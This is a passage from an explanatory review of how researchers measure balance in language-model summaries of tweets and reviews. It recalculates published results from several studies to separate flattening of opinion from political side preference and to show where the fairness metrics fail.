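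The scores disagree because the proportional standard counts reviews, while Equal Coverage also takes account of how much the reviews on each side repeat one another. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the critics support each critical statement and a fraction *b* of the fans support each favourable one. The critics' average coverage is then *a* times the critical share of the summary, and the fans' is *b* times the favourable share. These are equal when:

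critical share of the summary = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If all the critics agree with each other and so do the fans, *a* and *b* are both 1, and Equal Coverage requires an even split. If all eight reviewers make different points, *a* is 1/6 and *b* is 1/2, and the required share is 75%, the same as under the proportional standard. In mixed cases, the required share can be below 50% or above 75%.

| Six critics | Two fans | Critical share required by Equal Coverage | A 62.5% critical summary favours |
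|---|---|---|---|
| All make the same points | Both make the same points | 50% | The critics |
| All make different points | Make different points | 75% | The fans |
| All make the same points | Make different points | 33% | The critics |
| All make different points | Both make the same points | 86% | The fans |

The proportional standard requires 75% in every row. Under Equal Coverage, the opinion held by three-quarters of reviewers would make up less than half of the statements in the third row.

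A complete summary can also fail under this formula. The kettle summary includes every point the reviewers made, but it fails because each critic made five points and each fan made only three. It would have to drop two of the five faults to score 0.

The score also depends on how much the inputs repeat each other. If all eight reviewers make different points, each review supports few statements, so coverage is low on both sides and the gaps between them are small. Li and colleagues therefore give reference values for each dataset. Sentences picked at random from the input score 0.062 on Amazon reviews and 0.013 on a set of tweets for and against targets such as Hillary Clinton. A score of 0.03 is therefore about half the random level on the reviews but more than double it on the tweets.

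Equal Coverage and a proportional measure based on BARTScore were almost uncorrelated when Li and colleagues calculated both for the same summaries by four models. On Amazon reviews, the rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.02, where 1 would mean that both measures put the summaries in the same order and 0 that their orders are unrelated. The measures' different standards would explain some of this, but noise in both would also push the correlation towards zero.

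### What an average over many summaries hides

An average can hide errors that point in opposite directions. The earlier example had two mirrored inputs, one with 15 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning tweets and the other with the numbers reversed. The table shows the scores of four of the models described there, with SOF calculated from each side's average shortfall over both summaries.

| What the model does | SPD, mostly left input | SPD, mostly right input | Average SPD | BUR | UER | SOF |
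|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flattens | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Exaggerates the majority | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Prefers the left | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Flattening and exaggeration are opposite failures, but they have identical averages on every score. Only the signed SPD for each input distinguishes them, so readers can't tell which one a model does from a paper that reports only averages or only absolute values.

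Coverage Parity, Li and colleagues' score for a whole collection, cancels errors in the same way:

Coverage Parity = average over the sides of |mean, over all that side's texts in the collection, of (coverage of the text − mean coverage in its own input)|

If a second kettle has six fans and two critics, and its summary has five favourable statements and three critical ones, Equal Coverage is again 0.125, but this time the fans are over-represented. Across both kettles, six critical reviews are 0.0625 above the mean for their own input and two are 0.1875 below it. These differences add up to zero, as do those of the favourable reviews, so Coverage Parity is 0 even though both summaries over-represented the majority by Li and colleagues' own standard.

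Coverage Parity is useful for detecting a preference for one side, as long as each side is the majority equally often. If most products had mainly favourable reviews, a tendency to favour majorities would look like a preference for praise. Li and colleagues chose their inputs to avoid this.

### Summaries too short to be proportional

In a four-statement summary, a 10% minority's proportional share is 0.4 of a statement. The best a model can do is include one minority statement in 40% of its summaries and none in the rest. The minority's average share is then 10%, and the average SPD is 0. But the 60% of summaries that leave the minority out all fail the 0.8 test, so the BUR is 60%.

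Balanced inputs have the same problem. The most even split of three statements is 2 to 1, which gives one side 33%. That is below the required 40%, so every three-statement summary counts as unfair.

Chance also inflates any score that ignores direction. Suppose a summary has four statements, each equally likely to come from either side of a balanced input. The model has no preference, so its signed SPD averages 0, but its absolute SPD averages 0.19 and its BUR is 62.5%. Researchers who report absolute scores need a baseline like this to show how much of the error exceeds chance.

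### Scores that hardly move

The formulas also reveal something strange in a published set of results. Suppose we apply a measure that scores every summary as an even split, whatever it contains, to three equally large groups of inputs: one balanced, one with 75% from one side, and one with 75% from the other.

| Input | BUR | UER | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% from one side | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
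| 75% from the other side | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Average | 66.67% | 8.33% | 8.33% |

*REFER*, a study of prompts, used this design with 900 sets of political tweets and measured the summaries with BARTScore. Before adding their own frequency prompts, Huang and colleagues tested five models with five kinds of prompt each. In 19 of the 25 combinations, the BUR was 66.67%, or 600 of 900 summaries. In the other six, it was between 66.33% and 66.78%, within three summaries of that count. The UER was between 8.4% and 8.9%, and the SOF between 8.2% and 8.7%. The frequency prompts changed the BUR by at most about two percentage points.

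Huang and colleagues don't compare their results with those of a constant even split, but their appendix makes the comparison possible by giving the SOF for each group of inputs. Under the plainest prompt, it is about 0.01 for balanced tweets, 0.12 for mostly Republican ones and 0.13 for mostly Democratic ones. A constant even split would give 0, 0.125 and 0.125. With two sides, the gap between input and summary is at most twice the UER, so these figures imply that the Republican share of the summaries was about half whichever side had the majority in the input.

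A result near 50–50 could mean that the models wrote evenly split summaries, or that the measure hardly responds to what they wrote. BARTScore compares the summary with all of a side's tweets at once, so adding more tweets with the same message, or another sentence about them in the summary, may barely change the score. If the two sides' scores differ by only a few hundredths, softmax converts them to a nearly even split.

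The same appendix contains evidence against the first explanation. Huang and colleagues also measured these summaries with the classifier-based SPD and reported absolute values. Evenly split summaries would score 0 for balanced inputs and 0.25 for either kind of lopsided input. They found 0.33 to 0.39 for balanced inputs, 0.55 to 0.62 for mostly Republican ones and 0.10 to 0.15 for mostly Democratic ones.

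On mostly Republican inputs, an error towards the right can't exceed 0.25, so the errors there must be largely towards the left. If the errors on the other inputs are also towards the left, the classifier labelled roughly 85% of the statements as left-leaning in all three groups. In that case, the input mix made little difference by either measure, but the left's share is near 50% by one and near 85% by the other. Either the models wrote mostly left-leaning statements whatever they were given, or the classifier tends to label plain summary prose as left. People would have to read and count the statements to find out which.

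The scores for reviews vary more, with a BUR between 54% and 63% for the same 25 combinations. This suggests some response to the reviews, but reviews differ more in length than tweets, and unequal lengths could produce part of the variation even if the opinions were always split equally.

### Checks against human judgement

Zhang and colleagues had four annotators examine 50 examples: 20 sets of Claritin tweets, 20 sets of Yelp reviews and 10 debate transcripts. The annotators broke each summary into facts and recorded which side's texts implied each one. On the Claritin tweets, the shares calculated with BARTScore correlated with the annotators' shares at about 0.91.

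This is the best evidence for BARTScore, but it is limited. Zhang and colleagues chose the temperature of 0.1 because it fitted these human labels, so the 0.91 shows how well the tuned method fits those labels, not how well it works on new examples. The two groups compared were men and women writing about an allergy drug. Nobody has used human labels to show that the same temperature suits Democrats and Republicans.

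Zhang and colleagues also tested extreme cases by replacing each of 100 Claritin summaries with five copied tweets, either all from men or in the same gender proportions as the input. All three matching methods clearly separated the two sets. N-gram matching gave the all-male summaries the mildest bias scores, because women had used many of the same words. Copied tweets are much easier to match than rewritten sentences, so this test shows only that the methods can detect severe bias under easy conditions.

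Human judgements of fairness also depend on what annotators are asked to do. When annotators counted facts, 82% of GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries were unfair, compared with 45% when they gave an overall rating. An older OpenAI model looked fairer than GPT-3.5 by the count but less fair by the rating.

Li and colleagues tested Equal Coverage on 25 summaries of Amazon reviews, all chosen because Equal Coverage and a proportional measure based on BARTScore disagreed about them. Three annotators recruited online judged whether each summary leaned negative, leaned positive or was fair. Their verdicts were closer to Equal Coverage for 17 summaries and to the proportional measure for 8. The annotators agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

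Li and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but the sample is small. A fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 25 tosses about 5% of the time. The instructions matter more than the sample size, because Li and colleagues told the annotators to work out what percentage of each side's unique opinions the summary mentioned, and to call it fair if the percentages were about equal. This rule ignores how many reviewers hold an opinion, so it was bound to count against the proportional measure where the two conflicted. The result therefore doesn't show which standard ordinary shoppers would choose.

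The rule also differs slightly from Equal Coverage. Annotators who followed it would call the kettle summary fair because it mentions every point from both sides, but by Equal Coverage the summary has too much criticism.

Coverage Parity appears to do even better in the same study, where it correctly identified the over-represented sentiment in 95% of 5,000 groups of summaries, compared with 5% for SOF. But Li and colleagues created these groups by repeatedly resampling the 25 summaries, so the groups contain no more human judgements than the original set.

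Both scores are also uncertain because they depend on an entailment model whose accuracy on reviews and tweets is untested. Li and colleagues knew of no suitable test data. The model matched about 88% of the statements in GPT-3.5's summaries to a source, and 79% of those in summaries by a small Llama 2 model. The summariser may have invented the rest, or the entailment model may have missed their sources.

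They also repeated the calculations with two other entailment models. For Amazon reviews, all three models ranked the summarisers similarly, with correlations of at least 0.73 for Coverage Parity. For political tweets, two of the three correlations were close to zero (−0.13 and 0.01). A ranking of summarisers by Coverage Parity on those tweets may therefore depend more on the entailment model than on the summarisers themselves.

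A better check would use summaries whose correct score is known in advance. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) describes such a test set for summaries of one political side's views. People highlighted the passages that support that side's position, and the researchers made deliberately faulty points by borrowing from the opposing side or reversing the meaning. To test measures of balance in the same way, researchers could write summaries of the same tweets with 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 splits of opinion, in a language model's style, and check whether each measure scores them differently.

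## Changing the share of left and right tweets

Researchers can tell flattening from a side preference only by making each side the majority in turn. Huang and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of political bias, using nine versions of the language models BART, T5 and GPT-2. These models date from 2019 and 2020 and have 60 million to 774 million parameters, so the results don't describe current products. The published scores are still useful because readers can use them to calculate flattening and side preference separately, which the paper doesn't do.

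### Nine models and three mixes

Huang and colleagues made 300 inputs of 20 tweets each from the 2016 election tweets, leaving out the neutral ones. A hundred inputs were evenly split, a hundred had 15 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning tweets, and a hundred had the reverse. Each model first summarised them without any training on tweet summaries. The score is the average second-order SPD, where −0.10 means the left got 10 percentage points too much.

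| Untuned model | 75% left | Balanced input | 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | 0.1219 | −0.0262 | −0.2285 |
| BART Large | 0.0708 | −0.0240 | −0.2279 |
| Distil GPT-2 | 0.0321 | −0.1154 | −0.3520 |
| GPT-2 | −0.0115 | −0.0345 | −0.2839 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.0160 | −0.0162 | −0.2619 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.0345 | 0.0012 | −0.2913 |
| T5 Small | 0.0424 | −0.0415 | −0.1957 |
| T5 Base | −0.0390 | −0.1385 | −0.2479 |
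| T5 Large | 0.1205 | −0.0160 | −0.2698 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the nine models represent both sides fairly when the input is balanced or leans left, but all nine under-represent a right-leaning majority. They call this a left-leaning bias and find no clear relationship between it and model size. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) later cited the study as evidence that small models favour left-of-centre positions.

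That interpretation fits the last column better than the other two. On balanced inputs, seven of the nine models were within five points of an even split. On left-majority inputs, BART Base and T5 Large underrepresented the left by about 12 points, which a general bias toward the left would not explain.

### Separating flattening from side preference

Let a text's balance be its left share minus its right share. The balance is +0.5 for an input that is 75% left, 0 for an even one and −0.5 for one that is 75% right. Suppose that the summary's balance follows a straight line:

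summary balance = *b* × input balance + *c*

Here *b* is the response to the mix, and *c* is a constant shift towards one side. Putting this into the formula for second-order SPD gives:

score on left-majority input = 0.25 × (1 − *b*) − *c*/2

score on right-majority input = −0.25 × (1 − *b*) − *c*/2

Flattening pushes the two scores in opposite directions, while a side preference pushes them in the same direction. Averaging the scores therefore removes the flattening, and subtracting them removes the side preference:

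side preference = (score on left-majority input + score on right-majority input) ÷ 2

*b* = 1 − 2 × (score on left-majority input − score on right-majority input)

A negative side preference favours the left. The balanced inputs are a check on the straight line. If the line is right, their score should equal the side preference.

For untuned BART Base, the scores of 0.1219 and −0.2285 give a response of 0.30 and a side preference of −0.05. When the left's share of the tweets fell by 50 points, its share of the summaries fell by only 15, from 63% to 48%. The left's share of the summaries was also about five points too high on average. The score on balanced inputs was −0.03, reasonably close to the side preference.

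The same calculation gives a response between 0.22 and 0.58 for all nine models, with an average of 0.41. Every model also has a side preference of 5 to 16 points for the left. Huang and colleagues mention only the side preference, although the response accounts for more of the error on right-majority inputs in most of the models.

Some of the variation between models is probably noise. If each summary had four statements that fell on either side at random, the average left share over 100 summaries would typically be off by about 2.5 points, and the calculated response by about 0.07. Errors of that size could change the ranking of the models but are far too small to explain the difference between 0.41 and 1. The inputs also share tweets, since the 100 left-majority inputs needed 1,500 left-leaning tweets and the collection has only 658. The t-tests in the paper's appendix can't serve as margins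 of error for these scores. For BART Base, the largest error (−0.2285) has a t-value of only −1.12, while the smallest (−0.0262) has a t-value of 4.92.

### Where the straight line fails

GPT-2 Large has a response of 0.49 and a side preference of −0.16, so its score on balanced inputs should be about −0.16, but it was 0.0012. The left's share of its summaries was 78% for left-majority inputs, 50% for balanced ones and 54% for right-majority ones. This share increased when the left's share of the tweets rose above half but didn't decrease when it fell below half, so a single response of 0.49 doesn't describe the model's behaviour in either direction.

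We can see how common this is by calculating the response separately for each half of the range:

| Untuned model | Response over the whole range | From balanced to 75% left | From balanced to 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| BART Large | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Distil GPT-2 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
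| GPT-2 Large | 0.49 | 1.14 | −0.17 |
| T5 Small | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| T5 Base | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| T5 Large | 0.22 | 0.45 | −0.02 |

All nine models responded more to additional left-leaning tweets than to additional right-leaning ones, though the difference was negligible for T5 Base. The three larger GPT-2 models responded almost proportionally to additional left-leaning tweets and not at all to additional right-leaning ones. Their "side preference" averages almost no lean on two kinds of input with a large lean on the third.

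The GPT-2 figures need some caution because those models barely summarised, and text that has little to do with the tweets can't reflect their mix of left and right very well. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. On a separate test set, the untuned GPT-2 models scored between 9 and 11, compared with about 22 for BART and up to 27 for T5.

### Four ways of tuning the models

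Huang and colleagues then trained each model to summarise tweets. Their training data came from a collection of 2,214 clusters, each with about 30 tweets posted on the same day about the same subtopic. Some clusters concerned COVID-19 and others politics between 2014 and 2016. They compared four methods:

- Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters.
- Adapter tuning inserts small new layers and trains only those.
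- Prefix tuning trains a set of extra vectors that the model processes ahead of the input, and leaves the rest alone.
- Last-layer tuning changes only the final layer of the part that writes the text.

The results for BART Base show why it helps to separate the two effects. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| BART Base | 75% left | Balanced | 75% right | Response | Side preference |
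|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.1219 | −0.0262 | −0.2285 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.1111 | −0.2582 | −0.4617 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| Adapter tuning | −0.0090 | −0.0530 | −0.1106 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.1666 | 0.0502 | −0.1083 | 0.45 | +0.03 |
| Last-layer tuning | 0.0247 | −0.0470 | −0.2370 | 0.48 | −0.11 |

Full fine-tuning added a large preference for the left without changing the response. When the tweets were 75% right-leaning, 71% of the statements in the summaries were left-leaning. Adapter tuning hardly changed the side preference but raised the response to 0.80, by far the highest in the study. In both cases the balanced score is within three points of the calculated side preference, so the straight line describes the results fairly well.

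Full fine-tuning caused damage that the score on left-majority inputs alone does not show. That score moved from 0.12 to −0.11, almost the same distance from zero, because the new lean towards the left more than offset the flattening of the left's majority.

The side preferences of all nine models, again calculated from the published scores, are as follows:

| Model | Untuned | Full | Adapter | Prefix | Last layer |
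|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| BART Large | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Distil GPT-2 | −0.16 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.34 | −0.22 |
| GPT-2 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| T5 Small | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
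| T5 Base | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| T5 Large | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.49 | −0.15 |

Tuning strengthened the preference for the left in 26 of 36 cases, which supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that tuning usually adds to the lean. In 27 of the 36, the tuned model also followed its input less closely than before. Adapters produced a weaker lean than full fine-tuning in eight of the nine models, all except T5 Small, and they lowered BART's ROUGE scores only slightly.

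T5 Large with prefix tuning gave the most extreme result. The classifier labeled between 98.8% and 99.3% of its statements as left-leaning, whatever the mix of tweets, and the model's response was 0.01. Either the balance of the input had stopped affecting what the model wrote, or the model wrote sentences that the classifier nearly always labeled as left-leaning.

Huang and colleagues also tuned the models on one topic at a time and found that methods that change few parameters lost much of their advantage. They concluded that such methods need varied training data. The adapter results support this, since eight of the nine models leaned more strongly when trained only on COVID-19 tweets than when trained on both topics. With full fine-tuning, though, a single topic often helped. Eight of the nine models leaned less when trained only on election tweets than when trained on both topics, and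 BART Base's side preference went from −0.29 to −0.15. Each single-topic set is smaller than the combined one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Who lost space, and what the averages hide

The response was below 1 in all 45 combinations of model and tuning. If models tended to drop the minority, it would have been above 1, so the averages do not support the claim that models overweight majorities, at least for these models and tweets.

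Before tuning, a left-leaning minority with 25% of the tweets got 45% to 60% of the statements. A right-leaning minority of the same size got 21% to 37%, close to its share or above it. A right-leaning majority was the most underrepresented, with 75% of the tweets but only 40% to 55% of the statements.

After full fine-tuning, a right-leaning minority now got less than its 25% share of the space in six of the nine models, and only 9% in BART Large. A left-leaning minority still got at least half the space in every model. The right-leaning minorities therefore lost space because of their political leaning, not just their size.

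These results are averages, and individual summaries may look very different. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of right-majority inputs, of which 48 are entirely left-leaning and 52 entirely right-leaning. The left's average share is 48%, about the same as for untuned BART Base. Every summary leaves out one side, but the average is the same as if each were split almost evenly. The 2024 paper gives only averages of signed scores, which can't distinguish these cases.

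*REFER*, by Huang and colleagues, gives some evidence about newer models. On balanced tweets, the unsigned errors averaged at least 0.33, which means the larger side had at least 83% of the statements on average. The average error expected by chance in four-statement summaries is 0.19. If the labels are right, many individual summaries largely left out one side.

### Whether each stance appears at all

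An earlier study by Huang and colleagues (2023) looked directly at omissions, using 178 clusters of about 21 COVID-19 tweets each. The topics were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), stay-at-home orders and face masks. A classifier labelled every tweet and summary sentence as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers then compared the set of stances in each summary with the set in its tweets.

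They score this with F1, which combines precision (the share of the summary's stances that are in the tweets) and recall (the share of the tweets' stances that are in the summary):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one example, the tweets about stay-at-home orders contain all three stances (support, opposition and neutral). One tweet calls staying at home a matter of public health, another calls the orders a disgrace in a "free" country, and a third criticises a trade union without taking a side on the orders. ChatGPT's summary contains only support and opposition, so its precision is 2/2, its recall 2/3 and its F1 0.8. A summary by Pegasus, another language model, contains only neutral sentences and has an F1 of 0.5.

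Huang and colleagues also measured how close each summary was in meaning to the tweets as a whole. They turned the tweets and the summary into lists of numbers, averaged each set, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Across the eight systems they tested, the closest summaries were often not the ones with the most stances. The table gives four examples for stay-at-home orders and masks.

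| System | Orders: closeness | Orders: F1 | Masks: closeness | Masks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid TF-IDF (copies sentences) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| TextRank (copies sentences) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| BART | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Hybrid TF-IDF was the closest in meaning on all three topics but came fourth, seventh and sixth for stances. This makes sense because a sentence that resembles the average tweet probably expresses the most common stance. A summary can repeat that stance several times and stay close to the average while leaving out everyone who disagrees.

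The mask results look more dramatic than they should. Hybrid TF-IDF and TextRank copy sentences from the tweets, so nearly every stance in their summaries should also appear in the tweets. But their precision on masks was only 0.40 and 0.30. The classifier must often have labelled a copied sentence differently from the tweets, perhaps because the sentence had lost its context. Precision for copied sentences was also well below 1 on the CDC, where Huang and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets about Anthony Fauci.

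Of the three topics, stay-at-home orders give the most reliable results, since the copying systems had a precision of at least 0.98. The differences in F1 are smaller there, but the conclusion still holds. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between closeness and F1 was about zero. Recall was between 0.58 and 0.70, so even the best system left out about 30% of the stances in an average cluster. Length limits explain part of this. The researchers limited ChatGPT to four sentences and a fixed length, which cut its last sentence short in the example above.

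These results are compatible with flattening, because a system can give minority stances plenty of space on average and still omit a stance from a third of its summaries.

### Could the tweets or the labels explain the lean?

Symmetric classifier errors turn a perfect response of 1 into about 0.83. Correcting for them raises the response of untuned BART Base from 0.30 to 0.36 and that of the version with adapters from 0.80 to 0.96, an almost proportional response.

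Asymmetric classifier errors could create a false lean to the left, but they would also do so on balanced inputs. GPT-2 Large had almost no lean on those inputs, yet was 29 points too far left on right-majority inputs. Constant error rates also can't explain why the models responded in only one direction, because they would shrink the measured responses to left-majority and right-majority inputs by the same factor. If anything, the classifier's training data would favour mislabelling left-leaning text as right-leaning, since two-thirds of the labelled tweets were right-leaning and classifiers tend to assign the more common label in unclear cases.

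The effect of tuning is harder to judge because tuned models write tidier sentences, which the classifier may rate as more left-leaning than slogans. But tidiness alone does not seem to explain the lean, since fully tuned BART Base and the version with adapters had almost the same ROUGE-1 (32.0 and 31.9), yet their side preferences were −0.29 and −0.06.

The two sides' tweets also differ in ways other than politics, and this problem is harder to fix. If right-leaning tweets contain more insults, a model that tones down insults may remove the words the classifier uses to identify right-leaning text. If one side repeats its slogans more often, a model that merges repetitions will give that side less space even if it has no political preference.

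Merging repeated points could also produce the flattening. Suppose 15 tweets on one side make six distinct points, because some repeat each other, and five tweets on the other side make four. A summary that makes each point once gives the majority 60% of the space instead of 75%. If this happens whichever side is larger, the response is 0.4, almost exactly the average of the nine untuned models. Such a summary might be perfectly fair under the coverage standard. Researchers could test for these differences by rewriting each tweet to support the other candidate in the same style and repeating the experiment.

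The half weight for sentences containing "the minority" works in the opposite direction, making flattening look weaker than it is. The training summaries use this phrase as part of a template, so the half weight should mostly affect the tuned models. Suppose a tuned model writes three statements for the majority and one that begins "The minority", which is proportional for a 75–25 input. With the half weight, the majority's share counts as 86% and the minority's as 14%, and swapping the sides gives a response of 1.43. The half weight may have inflated the 0.80 for BART Base with adapters.

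### Newer models

The closest repetition is *REFER*, with the same election tweets, the same three mixes and the same classifier, but 30 tweets per input. Its five models are more recent, though all of them were available by 2024. For the plainest prompt, the published errors have no signs, but as explained earlier, those on right-majority inputs must be largely towards the left. If the other errors are too, the formulas give the following:

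| Model | Error, 75% left | Error, balanced | Error, 75% right | Response | Side preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.375 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.335 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.325 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.04 | −0.350 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.380 |

The side preference is within 0.01 of the balanced error in every row, so the assumption about the signs is probably right. If the errors on left-majority inputs were towards the right, GPT-3.5's side preference would be −0.225, which is far from 0.38 in size.

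The evidence that newer models lean left is weaker than the size of their scores suggests, because a poor classifier could produce the same scores. Taken at face value, the scores show that these models flatten opinion far more than BART or T5 did and lean much further left. But if the classifier recognised 92.5% of left-leaning statements and only 17.5% of right-leaning ones, perfectly proportional summaries would yield GPT-3.5's scores to within 0.01. That would be a large drop for a classifier that was 91.6% accurate on tweets and evidently worked on the output of BART Base with adapters, but nobody has shown that it works on GPT-4o's prose.

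In *Less Is More?*, Huang and colleagues used the same tweets and classifier but tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and TinyLlama. They again report a lean to the left, though only on balanced inputs. Their tables give the unmodified models identical scores on tweets and on reviews. At least one set of scores is presumably a mistake, so the size of the lean is uncertain.

Studies of news articles show that a left lean is not universal. The two Gemma-3 models mentioned earlier leaned right on balanced input. *When Bigger Isn't Better* also reports that its 13 models consistently gave too little space to the centre and too much to both partisan sides. By contrast, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that summaries from nine models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, drifted towards the centre. The two studies used different articles and rated the summaries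 differently, and neither switched which side had the majority in the input.

The direction of the lean can also depend on the subject and the source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined summaries of news articles by topic. Of the neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% received a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. The figures were 10% and 4% for abortion, and 10% and 2% for immigration, traditionally a Republican issue. Neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries 9% of the time and left-leaning ones 1% of the time. A side preference measured on tweets from the 2016 election may therefore be specific to the subjects and speakers of that campaign, and a model could show a different one on tweets about taxes or crime.

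## Changing the share of positive and negative reviews

The tweets in the last section all came from one election, and a classifier of uncertain accuracy scored the summaries. Reviews allow a cleaner test of the input's effect, because reviewers usually give a rating along with their text. Two studies varied the mix of positive and negative reviews, and their results seem to conflict. The summaries changed too little with the mix in one study and favoured whichever side was larger in the other.

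### Deleting film reviews

*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) used 9,095 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with about 27 short reviews per film. The site's staff write a brief summary of the critics' views, and its "Tomatometer" gives the percentage of reviews that are positive. A good summary's tone should match this percentage. To measure tone, the researchers trained BERT, a language model, to rate how positive a text is on a continuous scale. Its ratings of the staff's summaries had a correlation of 0.84 with the Tomatometer.

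They then took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive ones, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, while keeping all the negative ones. They repeated this with the sides reversed. If a film has 10 reviews of each kind, deleting one positive review lowers the positive share from 50% to only 47%, deleting five lowers it to 33%, and deleting all ten lowers it to 0%. The deletions also shorten the input, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mix as well as swapping the majority would.

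In the staff's summaries of the original reviews, tone rose about one for one with the share of positive reviews, but in most of the models' summaries it rose less. DeYoung and colleagues also found that the models tended to jump between low and high ratings and missed smaller changes in the mix of reviews.

They use R² to report how closely tone followed the mix of positive and negative reviews. An R² of 1 means that all the points lie on a straight line. The table shows some of the 15 systems they tested.

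| System | R², original reviews | R², after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT (copies sentences) | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| T5 Small | 0.441 | 0.447 |
| Staff of Rotten Tomatoes | 0.697 | |

For film reviews, only GPT-4 showed the substantial drop that DeYoung and colleagues describe after the deletions. Its R² fell by 0.35, while no other system's fell by more than 0.06, and seven of the 15 systems improved.

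They guess that GPT-4 may have memorised the original summaries during training, or that losing the strongly worded reviews may have made the task harder. The second guess doesn't explain why the other systems coped with the same deletions. The first is consistent with the prompt, which gave GPT-4 the film's title. A model that has memorised how critics received a famous flop can match the Tomatometer without weighing the reviews in the prompt, and it may give the same verdict after the negative ones are deleted. Researchers could check this by changing the titles and the actors' names.

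DeYoung and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to act as a professional film critic and write an "opinionated summary" in its own words. They chose this wording because earlier versions produced a separate summary of each review. Such an instruction may make a model more likely to take a side on a film that divided the critics, so the result may not apply to a neutral request.

The evidence for flattening is the slope of the lines, while the drop in R² shows that GPT-4's tone became less predictable. GPT-4's two R² values are almost exactly the squares of its correlations (0.900 and 0.677), so they measure how closely its summaries followed a straight line, whatever its slope. If a model's summaries went from 45% to 55% positive as the reviews went from all negative to all positive, its R² could be 1 even though the slope would be only 0.1.

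A single rating for tone also misses disagreement among critics, which a reader would notice. A summary with one very positive sentence and one very negative sentence can get the same middling rating as a summary that calls the film "watchable".

### Changing the order of the input

The order of the reviews shouldn't affect the summary's verdict. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each film's reviews 100 times and had the models summarise every version. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only 10 shuffles of 100 inputs. Most systems' summaries varied considerably in tone between shuffles. GPT-4's varied less, and QT's stayed the same because it is designed to ignore order. GPT-4's answers can differ between runs even on identical input, so order may not account for all of its variation.

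Putting reviews in random order adds noise to individual summaries but doesn't favour either side across many products. A site that always lists the newest or most praised reviews first could make its summaries lean consistently one way. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of placing one group's tweets first. They used 25 topics with 90 tweets each, 30 from each of three dialect groups: African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Seven models summarised the tweets in shuffled order and with each group placed first in turn.

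The researchers scored how closely each summary matched the meaning of each group's tweets, with 1 as the closest match. The table gives the gap in scores between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
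| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Summaries by BART and PRIMERA always matched the first group of tweets best, and shuffling the tweets nearly removed the gap. Claude 3 Opus's summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American ones in all four orders, so shuffling made no difference. These figures don't support Olabisi and Agrawal's conclusion that all the models favour the first group. Claude's result could reflect a preference for one side, or it could be because summaries in standard English resemble tweets in standard English regardless of content.

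Later studies mostly find small effects or none:

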